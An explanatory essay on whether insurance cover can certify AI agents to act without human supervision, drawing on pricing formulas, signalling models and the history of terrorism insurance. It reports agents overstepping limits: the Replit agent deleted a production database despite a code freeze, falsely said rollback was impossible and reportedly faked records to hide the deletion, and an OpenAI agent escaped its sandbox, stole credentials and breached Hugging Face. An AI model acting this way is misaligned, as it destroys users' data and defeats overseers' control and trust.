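# Can insurance markets certify when AI agents may act without human supervision?

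## What would it mean for an insurer to vouch for an unsupervised AI agent?

AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions with real effects, such as paying invoices or changing software. A company that runs one usually starts by having a person approve or watch what it does, and eventually has to decide whether that person can stop. One proposal is to let insurers answer that question. If an insurer, which would have to pay for the losses, will cover an unsupervised agent at an affordable price, the company (and perhaps a court or a regulator) would take that as evidence that the agent is safe enough. Insurers have played a similar role before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) credits them with enabling developments from maritime trade to commercial nuclear power by limiting losses, pricing risk and spreading good practice.

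### Who paid for the Replit deletion?

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live production database. The database held 1,206 records on executives and almost as many on companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The agent then produced a message that restoring an earlier version was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and it worked, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported.

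Lemkin bore most of the loss from the deletion himself, in time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to "refund him for the trouble", in a post that NDTV quoted. A refund of his Replit spending would not have been large. On July 17, shortly before the deletion, he said he had run up $607.70 in usage charges in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan. No insurer appears in his account or in the press reports.

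If the data had been lost for good, he would probably have had little claim on Replit. The company's August 2026 terms, which postdate the incident, disclaim liability even for direct damages, as far as the law permits, according to *Limitation on all categories of damages*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such terms. Suppliers typically exclude liability for lost data and lost profits and cap the rest at the fees the customer paid, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to these contracts by the law firm Clifford Chance. Its examples include a coding agent that deletes a database and an agent that wrongly authorises a payment to a supplier. The loss therefore usually stays with the customer, who is the one with a reason to look for insurance.

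Lemkin already had a human approval step in one sense, since he had told the agent not to proceed without his approval, as Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported. He had also warned it eleven times in capital letters. But he had only given these instructions in a conversation, and nothing in the software blocked the deletion command until a person approved it. Lemkin concluded that he had no way to enforce a freeze on Replit at all.

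If the software had enforced an approval step, Lemkin would have seen the command, and he might well have refused it, given how often he had forbidden changes. But evidence suggests that people who approve commands often miss dangerous ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI developer Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission requests. They caught it 13.6 percent of the time, and only about 5 percent late in long sessions. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of requests. These figures may understate how carefully someone guarding a live business would check, because the testers had none of their own data at stake and Anthropic was arguing for its own automated replacement for these requests. However, Lemkin had worked with the agent for more than a hundred hours, and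 attention seems to be worst after long use.

Approval is one of several controls, and not always the strongest. In this case, separating the testing and production databases would have been more reliable. Replit used a single database for both, which gave the agent direct access to live data. After the incident, Masad announced that Replit would separate the two automatically, and by SaaStr's account that change alone would have prevented the deletion. Replit now makes users responsible for approving sensitive actions and, in its documentation, asks them for "a real review, not a click-through".

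### What agents do, and how closely people watch them

A chatbot answers a question and a person decides what to do with the answer, whereas an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an expense claim. The model reads photos of receipts, sorts the expenses and submits them through the company's system. If a hotel bill exceeds the nightly cap, it may pause to ask the user. The user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block".

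The important change for an insurer is that the agent's mistakes can cause losses directly. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) separates information risk, where the harm comes from what a system tells people, from action risk, where the system itself carries out the decision that causes the loss. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account loses money immediately, while bad advice about an invoice causes a loss only if somebody follows it.

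Engineers have classified automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Four levels of supervision are enough for discussing insurance.

A person can supervise an AI agent by approving each action before it takes effect, or by watching the agent act and stopping it if necessary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) calls the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". It uses "human off the loop" for review afterwards, where the agent acts first and then informs someone. With the least supervision, people rarely or never check what the agent does.

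Monitoring helps only if the person watching has time to react. On April 24, 2026, an agent found an access key in a configuration file, used it to reach a cloud platform, and deleted a company's production database and all its backups. *AI and the Law Series overview*, by the law firm Wilk Auslander, reports that the whole sequence took nine seconds. A person watching the screen could have done very little. Unsupervised operation therefore means that no person approves each action or can stop it in time. This includes cases where someone reviews the actions afterwards. Such a review can catch a pattern of errors before it grows, or lead someone to undo a reversible mistake, but it cannot prevent the first loss.

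Real products mix these degrees. At the "approver" level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the agent asks for a decision only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition the user has set. The paper lists "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem of that level. Users also move between degrees. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users moved towards automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong. Habit and growing trust have already led many people to stop approving each action, without any outside judgement of the risk.

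### What an insurer sells, and how it sets the price

An insurer takes on someone else's possible losses in return for a fixed payment, the premium. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. The retention is the part of a loss that stays with the policyholder, for example a deductible of the first $25,000. With that deductible and a limit of $1 million, the insurer pays $175,000 of a $200,000 loss. It pays $1 million of a $1.5 million loss, and the policyholder bears the other $500,000. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy.

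An underwriter decides whether an insurer will cover a risk, at what price and on what terms. Insurers buy cover against their own large losses from reinsurers, so an underwriter who agrees to cover an AI agent may depend on a reinsurer who has never seen it.

Policies can cover the buyer's own losses or the buyer's legal liability to others. Lemkin's missing data was his own loss, but he would have needed liability cover if one of the executives in the database had sued him. Companies often hold both kinds already, but it may be unclear whether either applies to an agent. The Replit agent used access it legitimately had, and Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), another law firm's note, advises policyholders to check whether their cyber cover requires an outside attacker, malicious intent or unauthorised credentials. Some policies expressly cover AI losses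 (affirmative cover), some do not mention them (silent cover) and some exclude them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps this division across the market.

The premium starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of each possible loss times its size, added up. A company with a 1 percent chance each year of losing $500,000 has an expected loss of $5,000 a year. An insurer that charged exactly $5,000 would not last. It has staff, brokers and claims handling to pay for, and it has to hold capital, money that it can draw on in a bad year and on which its investors want a return. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, write the premium for an agent's work as

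premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR95

Here θ is a loading on the expected loss and can represent the insurer's costs. CVaR95, the conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for bearing it.

With invented values of 0.3 for θ and 0.05 for λ, and full cover with no deductible, the first term is $6,500. Among the worst 5 percent of years, one in five contains the $500,000 loss, so the average loss across that 5 percent is $100,000 and the charge for capital is $5,000. The premium is $11,500, more than twice the expected loss.

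A second company has a 10 percent chance of losing $50,000. Its expected loss is also $5,000, but its average loss in the worst 5 percent of years is only $50,000, so its premium falls to $9,000. The two companies lose the same amount on average but pay different premiums. An insurer with cheaper capital would charge both less, even though neither had become safer.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

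The claim that insurers can vouch for unsupervised agents may mean that insurance is available for them, that it costs less when supervision is removed, or that an insurer's consent should count as permission to run an agent unsupervised. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

Availability is the easiest to establish. It requires a policy that covers the agent's unsupervised actions, with a limit that matches the losses the agent could plausibly cause, at a price the company will pay. The baseline is not using the agent for the work at all. Xu and colleagues consider automation acceptable to the buyer when its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the risk that remains with the user.

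There is clearly demand for such policies. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work in insurance, cite surveys in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions, and more than 90 percent wanted insurance tailored to the most advanced AI. Demand gives insurers a reason to sell cover, but a policy does not show that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised. Insurers also cover ships that sail into war zones if the premium is high enough. Whether agents meet the usual conditions for insurability is a separate question.

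The claim about price is much harder to support. An insurer would have to quote twice for the same agent doing the same work, with the same limit, retention and exclusions, once with a person approving each action and once without. The quote without human approval would have to be lower. Zhu expects it to be higher. He treats the degree of autonomy as a major factor in the price because it affects both how often insurance claims arise and how large they are.

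Even a distracted approver catches some mistakes, so removing the approver should lower the expected loss only if approval does harm, for instance because the approver introduces errors. A company might also get a lower quote by replacing approval with a better control, such as Replit's separate databases, but the discount would be for the new control, and keeping the approver as well might lower the price further.

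A company can save money by dropping human approval even if insured losses go up, as long as the premium rises by less than the approver costs. It therefore doesn't need the strict version of the price claim, which is probably false for most agents. This is a sensible business calculation, but it doesn't show that the insurer thinks the agent is safer alone, and it leaves out losses above the policy limit, excluded losses, and harm to people who never bring a claim.

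An insurer might charge less to cover an unsupervised agent than to cover a team of clerks doing the same work. That would be a reason to prefer the agent to the clerks, but not to remove supervision, because the agent with a supervisor might be cheaper to cover than either.

An insurance price alone cannot establish that courts, regulators or boards should treat an insurer's consent as permission for an agent to act unsupervised. Defenders of that view would have to show that the insurer's judgement accounts for harm to people outside the contract, and that it is at least as good as the judgement it would replace, whether a regulator's or the company's own. If an agent can cause $20 million of harm under a policy with a $1 million limit, the insurer has a financial reason to care about only the first million. For people outside the contract, the right comparison may be with the work not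 being done at all, since they bear some of the risk and may get none of the benefit.

### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices, and a clerk approves each payment before the money leaves. The agent has a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task with fixed permissions. It can only read invoices and prepare payments from one account. Xu and colleagues regard a defined role as a condition for insuring an agent, because without one an insurer can't compare the agent's past runs with its future ones.

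Agents of this kind cause 2 losses per 10,000 payments made without approval. This is the class rate, the average for a group of similar risks. An insurer uses it when a company's own record is too limited to rely on. A loss here means money that is sent to the wrong account or paid on a forged invoice, and is not recovered. The average loss is $50,000.

The clerk's approval prevents 60 percent of the losses and costs $4 in working time per payment. Sixty percent is generous compared with the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment, but a clerk who checks only payments and has the purchase order at hand could plausibly do better than a programmer interrupted mid-project.

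Without the clerk, the expected loss is 2/10,000 × $50,000, or $10 a payment. In a typical run of 10,000 payments, 9,998 go through without loss and the other two cost $100,000 in total.

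## When does an offer of insurance tell outsiders that something is safe?

Suppose an insurer agrees to cover the invoice agent without the clerk's supervision. The insurer may have read the agent's payment records and tested how it handles forged invoices, or it may have set the price from a two-page form. The company's suppliers, bank and shareholders don't know which, because they learn only that the agent is insured, and perhaps the limit and the price. The more often the insurer would have made the same offer for an agent with bad controls, the less they can conclude from the offer about whether this agent is safe.

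An invented example shows how much the insurer's thoroughness matters. Of 100 companies that apply for cover, 80 have a well-controlled agent and 20 have a badly controlled one. A thorough insurer accepts 90 percent of the good agents and 10 percent of the bad ones, so it covers 74 agents, of which 2 (2.7 percent) are bad. A lax insurer accepts 90 percent of the good agents and 80 percent of the bad ones, so it covers 88 agents, of which 16 (18 percent) are bad. That is only slightly below the 20 percent an outsider would have guessed without any insurer.

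A refusal is also stronger evidence of a bad agent when it comes from the thorough insurer. Of the 26 companies the thorough insurer turns away, 18 have bad agents, compared with 4 of the 12 the lax insurer turns away.

### Beck's claim about uninsurable risks

Sociologists argued about this kind of inference well before anyone insured AI agents. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who introduced his theory of the "risk society" in 1986, held that modern technology creates dangers that nobody can calculate. Sørensen (2018) explains in *Ulrich Beck* that most risk research treats risk as something that statistics can capture and insurance can handle, whereas Beck's theory centres on risks that neither can. If Beck is right, risk stops being controllable at the point where private insurers refuse to cover it.

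Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, described three features of these dangers: their causes and effects have no fixed location, their consequences are incalculable, and money cannot compensate for the harm. His examples include nuclear waste, financial crises and irreversible climate change. He also discussed terrorism, which became the main test of his claim about insurance.

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers routinely covered terrorism at no extra charge, according to Bougen (2009), in *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society*. *Should the Federal Government Backstop Insurance Industry Terrorism Coverage?*, from the Federalist Society, points out that they neither priced the risk nor held reserves for it, although bombers had attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995. After the 2001 attacks, insurers faced about $40 billion in claims.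 Outsiders could not have learned anything about the danger of terrorism from the fact that insurers covered it, because underwriters had not considered that danger.

Fifteen days after the September 11 attacks, the insurance industry told Congress that offering terrorism cover would become impossible. According to Bougen, the New Orleans airport had been paying $321,000 a year for $300 million of cover against essentially all risks, including terrorism. After September 20 it received an offer that excluded war and terrorism. Soon afterwards, one insurer offered $50 million of terrorism cover for $450,000, and another offered the same amount for just over $300,000. By late October the airport had a further offer of $100 million for $573,000. The price per million dollars of cover had fallen from $9,000 to roughly $6,000 within weeks, without any federal support.

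Bougen takes this as evidence that insurers had quickly learned enough to sell the cover. They may also have noticed how much frightened customers would pay. Either way, the threat to the airport can hardly have become controllable in five weeks.

Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, also concluded that the evidence challenges many of Beck's claims about insurability. They argue that insurers' perceptions of uncertainty, including the prospect of windfall profits, help create the crises in which cover disappears. Their book *Uncertain Business* draws on fieldwork in insurance against premature death, disability, earthquakes and terrorism. Insurers sell these policies even though, according to the book, scientific data on the risks may be absent, inadequate, contradictory or ignored.

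Burgess (2017), in *Individualization Revisited*, calls Beck's argument about uninsurable risks factually weak. He points out that even Japanese earthquakes and a repeat of September 11 have remained insurable, because the state stepped in as insurer of last resort. This objection seems weaker than the New Orleans case, because Beck's claim concerned private insurance, and a risk that needs state backing is close to what he meant by uninsurable. Beck may also have been right about the most extreme risks. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, thought it highly unlikely that the market alone would expand cover for catastrophic terrorism, such as attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

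The free terrorism cover is the more worrying part of this history for anyone who wants to use insurance as a certificate. It shows that insurers sometimes cover risks they haven't calculated, so a policy doesn't even prove that somebody has done the calculation.

Much of today's cover for AI agents resembles the free terrorism cover. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to losses from AI agents came from silent cover. A company with only silent cover can truthfully call its agent insured, even though no underwriter has assessed it.

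### What the insurer stands to lose

The argument for trusting insurers is that they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in the UK offer to assess AI systems, few if any of them certified by the national accreditation service. These firms care about their reputations, but unlike insurers they don't lose money in proportion to the risk they assess. Trout and colleagues conclude that insurability can become "a mark of confidence" in a technology and in how a company manages it. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI and would benefit if customers and regulators accepted this argument.

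An insurer usually loses more than an auditor if it misjudges an agent's safety. Suppose the invoice agent makes 10,000 payments a year. The insurer expects two losses averaging $50,000 and charges $130,000 for full cover, the expected loss plus 30 percent. If the agent causes six such losses, the insurer pays $300,000 and loses $170,000 before its other costs. An auditor who charged $20,000 to approve the same agent keeps the fee unless someone sues and wins.

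But ordinary policy terms sharply reduce how much the insurer can lose. With an annual limit of $250,000, it can lose at most $120,000 on this policy, however many losses the agent causes. If a reinsurer takes 80 percent of both the premium and the losses, the insurer can lose at most $24,000. The reinsurer then carries most of the risk, and it probably knows only what the insurer has told it about the agent.

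An insurer with a thousand such policies could still lose $24 million, so it has a strong reason to get the average right. But it has little reason to examine any particular agent, since a proper examination could easily cost more than $24,000. This is a serious problem for certification, because the suppliers want to know about the agent that pays their invoices, while the insurer can make a decent profit knowing only about agents in general.

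Some evidence suggests that insurers are not looking closely at how their policyholders manage AI risk. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, and underwriters may have picked the better-run companies, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

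### What an audit adds to an insurer's capital

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) formally models when an insurer's backing lets clients tell a good firm from an imitator. The firms are professional practices, such as radiology groups and translation agencies, that use AI to produce their work. Clients want to know whether a practice's staff still have the skill to catch the AI's errors, but they can't judge this from its reports because AI can write a fluent report for anyone.

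A practice can signal that it is good at catching errors by pledging to pay the client a fixed sum whenever it misses one and the client can prove it. A practice that catches most errors rarely has to pay. A less skilled practice would have to pay more often, so clients can treat a large enough pledge as a sign of skill.

Clients will only believe a pledge up to the amount they could collect. The practice sets aside its own capital, W, and an underwriter adds capacity, K. The underwriter charges (1 + λ) times the expected loss on its share of the pledge, where λ is the loading, which Xu and colleagues call θ. The underwriter also audits the practice. The audit's precision, q, is the probability that it reveals how good the practice is. If it does, the premium reflects the practice's true risk. Otherwise the practice pays a standard rate.

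Suppose W = $1 million, K = $10 million and λ = 0.2. Together the two pools of capital can back a pledge of $11 million, of which the practice bears one eleventh. Assume also that each year a careful practice has a 1 percent chance of having to pay and a careless one 5 percent, and that half the profession is careless, so the standard rate is based on the average of 3 percent.

Without an insurer, either practice can pledge only $1 million. The expected cost is $10,000 for the careful practice and $50,000 for the careless one, a gap of $40,000.

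If an underwriter that never audits adds $10 million to each practice's pledge, the careful practice still expects to pay $10,000 out of its own capital, and the careless one $50,000. Both pay the same premium of $360,000 (3 percent of $10 million, times 1.2), so the gap between their expected costs is still $40,000, even though the pledge is eleven times as large. With a perfect audit, the careful practice's premium would fall to $120,000 and the careless one's would rise to $600,000.

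| Arrangement | Careful practice's yearly cost | Careless practice's yearly cost | Gap | Informational capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m pledge, no insurer | $10,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $1m |
| $11m pledge, no audit (q = 0) | $370,000 | $410,000 | $40,000 | $1m |
| $11m pledge, q = 0.5 | $250,000 | $530,000 | $280,000 | $7m |
| $11m pledge, q = 1 | $130,000 | $650,000 | $520,000 | $13m |

The last column is what Bauer calls effective informational capacity. It measures how much of the pledge makes a practice's costs depend on its own quality, and multiplying it by the 4-point difference in risk gives the gap. Bauer proves that its maximum is

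W + (1 + λ)qK

If the practice bears a share r of a pledge D, its quality affects its costs directly through rD and indirectly through the premium on the remaining (1 − r)D. The premium reflects quality only with probability q, and when it does, each dollar of expected loss adds (1 + λ) dollars to it. The part of the practice's costs that depends on quality is therefore rD + (1 + λ)q(1 − r)D. When the pledge uses all the capital, rD equals W and (1 − r)D equals K, which gives the formula. If q = 0, the second term is zero, however large K is.

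Because of the loading, a fully informed insurer charges a careless practice $1.20 for every extra dollar of expected loss, so the $13 million in the last row is more than clients could ever collect.

Suppose clients will pay an extra $500,000 a year for a practice that posts the pledge. If the underwriter doesn't audit, the pledge costs a careless practice $410,000, so it posts one too and clients can't tell it from a careful practice. If the audit is perfect, the pledge would cost the careless practice $650,000, so it doesn't post one, while the careful practice still makes a good profit. Leaving aside administration costs, a perfect audit means that only the careful practice posts the pledge at any extra payment between $130,000 and $650,000. Without an audit, this happens only between $370,000 and $410,000. A $10 million pledge from an unaudited practice is still useful to clients as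 compensation, but it doesn't help them choose a practice.

### Class rates, leaked audits and who pays for the audit

The $360,000 premium comes from a class rate. Without an audit, the careful practice pays three times what its own risk would justify, and the extra $240,000 subsidises careless practices. Bauer compares this with an underwriter that bases its standard rate only on practices that post pledges. In his equilibrium, only careful practices do so, so the premium would be $120,000 and the pledge would separate careful from careless practices when clients pay between $130,000 and $170,000 extra. Class rating raises both ends of that range by $240,000, so a careful practice whose clients would pay an extra $150,000 can no longer use the pledge to show that it is careful.

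Audit results can also leak, for example through tender documents or brokers' ratings. Clients who hear what the auditor found have less use for the pledge, and in Bauer's model they pay less for it. With his illustrative values, a pledge can work for the largest share of jobs at an audit precision of 0.82 when 35 percent of the information leaks, and at 0.155 when 95 percent leaks. Practices that sell guarantees may dislike leaks, but clients who mainly want to know which practice is careful should welcome them, because they can then rely on the audit directly. The insurer is then acting as an inspector, and its capital matters much less.

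Bauer also finds that an underwriter acting alone would choose not to audit. Under class rating, the underwriter profits partly from overcharging careful practices, and an audit would end that overcharge. If the standard rate already reflects careful practices, an audit brings in no extra money. In both cases the audit itself costs money. This finding counts against the argument that insurers will investigate because their own money is at risk.

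The result is probably too pessimistic about real insurers. In the equilibrium Bauer studies, careless practices never buy the cover, so the underwriter doesn't risk insuring them. A real insurer that never checked would tend to attract bad risks, which gives it a reason to audit that the model leaves out. Still, much of the benefit of an audit goes to clients, who don't pay the insurer for it, so insurers may well audit less than clients would want. Bauer suggests policies that disclose how deep the audit is and charge for it separately. As far as he knows, nobody sells such a policy.

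### What carries over to an agent working alone

Read literally, Bauer's paper describes how an insurer could vouch for a company that keeps skilled people checking the AI. A company that dismissed its clerks would be the imitator. If AI agents worked alone, nobody would catch their errors, so every company's rescue probability, in Bauer's terms, would be zero. The gap between careful and careless companies would vanish, and no amount of audited capital could restore it.

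The arithmetic also works, however, if "careful" and "careless" describe an agent's controls, such as a block on payments to newly changed bank accounts. The 1 percent and 5 percent are then the chances that a well-controlled or a badly controlled agent causes a provable loss. A premium that is the same for both still cancels out, and an audit still makes the cost of a guarantee depend on the quality of the controls.

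Other parts of the model don't transfer as easily. Bauer's underwriter can inspect training logs, staff rosters and drills in handling errors, but it may not be possible to inspect an agent as well. He also treats the AI's failures as independent from one job to the next, whereas an invoice agent that misreads one supplier's format may misread it a thousand times. Most importantly, the model compares good companies with bad ones, so even a perfect audit would show only that this agent has better controls than a rival's, not that it is safe enough without the clerk.

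Bauer's results are about what a pledge costs after an audit. They don't establish the simpler argument that an agent must be good if an insurer examined it and agreed to cover it. Bauer says he has not shown that an insurer's decision to accept a customer separates good firms from bad. He also doesn't show that pledges would become common, since the same assumptions can support an outcome in which nobody posts one.

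### Insurers that post stakes for agents

An insurer could also set money aside for each agent in advance, where users can see it. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Insured Agents*, propose this for agents that deal with strangers online. The insurer deposits a stake on the agent's behalf and forfeits it if somebody proves that the agent misbehaved. The agent pays a premium and may also deposit a smaller stake of its own as a deductible.

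A user who suffers a loss files a claim and posts a small bond. The insurer checks the agent's records and either pays or refuses. If it refuses, the user can post another bond, which the insurer must match, and an arbitrator decides. The losing side forfeits its bond and pays the arbitrator's fee.

Hu and Chen prove that under three conditions there is an equilibrium in which the agent behaves honestly, the insurer pays valid claims and users pursue only valid ones:

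- 2L + B > F, where L is the user's loss, B the bond and F the arbitrator's fee. A user with a valid claim then finds it worth pursuing.
- S_I ≥ L, so the insurer's stake S_I is large enough to pay for the loss.
- S_A + V > G, so the agent's own deposit S_A plus the value V of its future business exceeds its gain G from misbehaving once.

The 2L looks like a mistake, because the proof includes the user's original loss when the user drops the claim but not when the user pursues it. Including it in both cases gives L + B > F, which is still easy to satisfy unless the loss is small compared with the fee.

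The insurer's stake does not affect the operator's incentive to be honest. Suppose the operator of an invoice agent can divert a $50,000 payment, and the insurer has staked the full amount. If the operator cheats, it gains $50,000 but loses its $5,000 deposit and future business worth $30,000, for a net gain of $15,000. The insurer's stake reimburses the victim, but it is not evidence that the operator is honest, and doubling it would not make cheating less profitable. This is similar to Bauer's result about unaudited capital.

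The insurer does have a reason to prevent this, since it would have to pay. It could demand a larger deposit or turn the operator away, provided it can tell which operators are dangerous. To help it tell, Hu and Chen propose giving it access to the agent's private logs without making them public, for example inside a sealed area of a computer's processor. In Bauer's terms, this access raises q. But Hu and Chen's proof doesn't model how well the insurer reads the logs, and it assumes an arbitrator who never errs and an insurer who can always pay.

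It also assumes that the agent chooses whether to misbehave. An agent that pays a forged invoice has usually made a mistake and gains nothing from it. A deposit can't deter a mistake, though it may give the company behind the agent a reason to improve its controls beforehand.

Hu and Chen present the scheme as a design pattern with many open problems, including collusion between insurers and agents and the danger that users will trust "insurance-backed" agents too much. Such overtrust could be worse in the layered version they describe, where one specialist insurer tests whether an agent resists attempts to talk it out of its rules, another checks its spending limits, and a master insurer posts the final bond partly on the strength of their certificates. Users see that the master insurer has put up money, even though the specialist insurers did the checking.

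### How a bad agent gets cover and a good one doesn't

A company that one insurer rejects can apply to another. In the example of 100 applicants, the thorough insurer accepted only 10 percent of bad agents. Suppose there are ten such insurers, which make mistakes independently, and every company keeps applying until one accepts its agent or all ten have rejected it. A bad agent then has a 65 percent chance of being insured. Practically all 80 good agents end up insured, along with about 13 of the 20 bad ones, so 14 percent of insured agents are bad instead of 2.7 percent, even though each insurer is as thorough as before. Outsiders would learn more if they also knew how many insurers had rejected the agent.

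Competition can also make insurers less careful. Trout and colleagues blame it for many of the problems they expect in AI insurance. They think that, by default, insurers will keep their loss data to themselves and reinsurers will tolerate lax underwriting by the insurers they back, which encourages a race to the bottom. An insurer that wants a share of a new market may accept agents it has doubts about, and if large losses are rare, it could take years to find out that it charged too little.

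Governments can also make an offer of insurance a weaker sign of safety. After September 11, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which promised insurers federal money after another attack. For at least its first two years, the Act also required insurers to offer terrorism cover to customers who asked for it, so an offer made under that requirement was not evidence that a building was safe.

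The federal money distorted prices as well. Bougen reproduces figures that an actuary gave a Senate hearing in 2004 for a $10 million building with $5 million of contents. Terrorism cover would cost $50,000 in a high-risk city such as New York, and about $71,500 if the act expired. Anyone who judged the danger by the subsidised price would have put it about 30 percent below the market's estimate. Relative prices were more useful. The same cover cost $6,200 in medium-risk cities such as Boston and $300 in most of the country, so a buyer could still see where insurers thought an attack was likely. Outsiders might likewise learn more about the safety of AI agents by comparing two quotes from one insurer than from either quote alone.

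Refusals are also hard to interpret. The New Orleans airport briefly could not get terrorism cover because insurers had just had a shock and did not know what to charge. Something similar may be happening with AI. Bauer notes that insurers began adding generative AI exclusions to general liability policies in January 2026. Such an exclusion applies to good and bad agents alike, so a company can't learn anything from it about its own agent. Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover AI, but they consider these exclusions prudent in older policies because the prices of those policies never allowed for AI agents.

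A good agent may also be too expensive to assess. If a proper test costs $50,000 and the policy would earn the insurer $20,000 a year after claims, the insurer may decline without running the test. Or the insurer may already cover hundreds of agents built on the same AI model and not want another. The insurer then faces a real risk from holding so many similar policies, but the agent it turned down may be better than those it already covers.

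A refusal means more when the insurer already knows the agent well. If an insurer has read the invoice agent's logs for a year and then declines to renew, while renewing cover for similar agents elsewhere, suppliers have good reason to worry. But the suppliers may never hear about it, since the company has little reason to tell them.

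## What makes a risk insurable, and where do AI agents fall short?

An insurer may turn down a good agent, or charge a great deal to cover it, because agents pose a kind of risk that insurance handles badly. Insurers often judge insurability by the criteria in Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, counts nine. Five are actuarial: losses should occur at random, the largest possible loss should be bearable, the average loss should be moderate, losses should be frequent enough to estimate, and the buyer shouldn't know much more about the risk than the insurer. Two concern the market: the premium should be adequate and the coverage limit acceptable. The last two require the cover to be legal and consistent with public policy.

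Leung and colleagues compress the list into six tests:

- losses happen by chance
- the insurer can assess their probability and size
- losses are independent of each other
- the maximum loss has a bound
- the premium is acceptable to both sides
- the losses don't come from intentional acts or moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else pays

A risk that fails one test of insurability can still be insured, because insurers can raise the price or lower the coverage limit. The Geneva Association also calls its own ratings subjective.

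The results depend heavily on what the agent may do. The invoice agent has a defined role with narrow permissions. A general-purpose agent might instead have an employee's login to email, files and cloud systems and do whatever staff ask of it. If both run unsupervised, they fare roughly like this:

| Test | Invoice agent | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance occurrence | Pass, if it can pay only approved accounts | Partial |
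| Assessable probability and size | Partial | Fail |
| Independence | Fail | Fail |
| Bounded maximum loss | Pass, if the bank enforces a cap | Fail |
| Affordable premium | Partial | Partial, at low limits only |
| No intentional act or moral hazard | Partial | Partial |

The invoice agent's risk is easier to assess because its payments are similar enough to count together, though few such agents have long track records. Both agents fail the independence requirement because agents built on the same AI model can make the same mistake at the same time.

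A defined role may help less than it seems to. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes in the Geneva Association's report that a general-purpose language model can respond to a very wide range of queries even in a specialised application, so insurers struggle to foresee everything that could go wrong. The invoice agent runs on such a model. Its permissions limit the damage it can do, but an insurer can't infer from them how often it will misread an invoice or follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in one.

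### Is a loss accidental if the agent disobeyed?

Insurance is meant for accidents, so a company that deliberately burns down its own warehouse can't claim for the loss. The Replit agent deleted a database that Lemkin had told it to leave alone and, according to Trout and colleagues, faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. They ask whether harm from deceptive or disobedient agents triggers policy exclusions, and think traditional policies don't adequately address this.

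It seems fairly clear that general liability cover depends on whether the policyholder intended the harm, not whether the agent did. *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims*, an article from the law firm Wiley, explains that the standard wording covers an accident that causes injury or damage "neither expected nor intended from the standpoint of the insured", meaning the company or person who bought the policy. Lemkin plainly didn't intend the deletion. Businesses can already insure against theft by their own employees, although the employees intend it. An agent's disobedience may even help the policyholder, because a written instruction not to do something is good evidence that the policyholder didn't intend it.

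It is harder to call a loss accidental when the agent does roughly what the company asked. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script*, a law firm's note from August 2026, describes an OpenAI agent whose task was to test its own hacking abilities. It escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, stole login credentials and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. It did this because it was the most efficient route to its goal, not because it had malfunctioned. OpenAI presumably didn't intend an attack on Hugging Face, but an insurer could argue that a company should expect break-ins when it sets an agent to hack. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) says that this and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta caused no reported damage. They may therefore never produce a claim that settles whether that argument holds.

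A court ruling against Meta could make it harder for policyholders to win insurance claims. Most courts treat an intentional act as an accident if its result was unexpected and unintended, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*. The court acknowledged that rule but applied it narrowly. Because Meta had intended the design choices that maximised engagement, the court held that the resulting harm was not an accident.

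An insurer would struggle to apply the same argument to dismissing the invoice clerk, even though that is also a deliberate choice. The company wants to save the clerk's time and doesn't want to lose any payments, though it can predict about two losses per 10,000. A taxi firm's collisions are still accidents even though the firm can predict them too. The company's position would be much weaker if it knew that the agent accepted a particular kind of forged invoice and left it running anyway.

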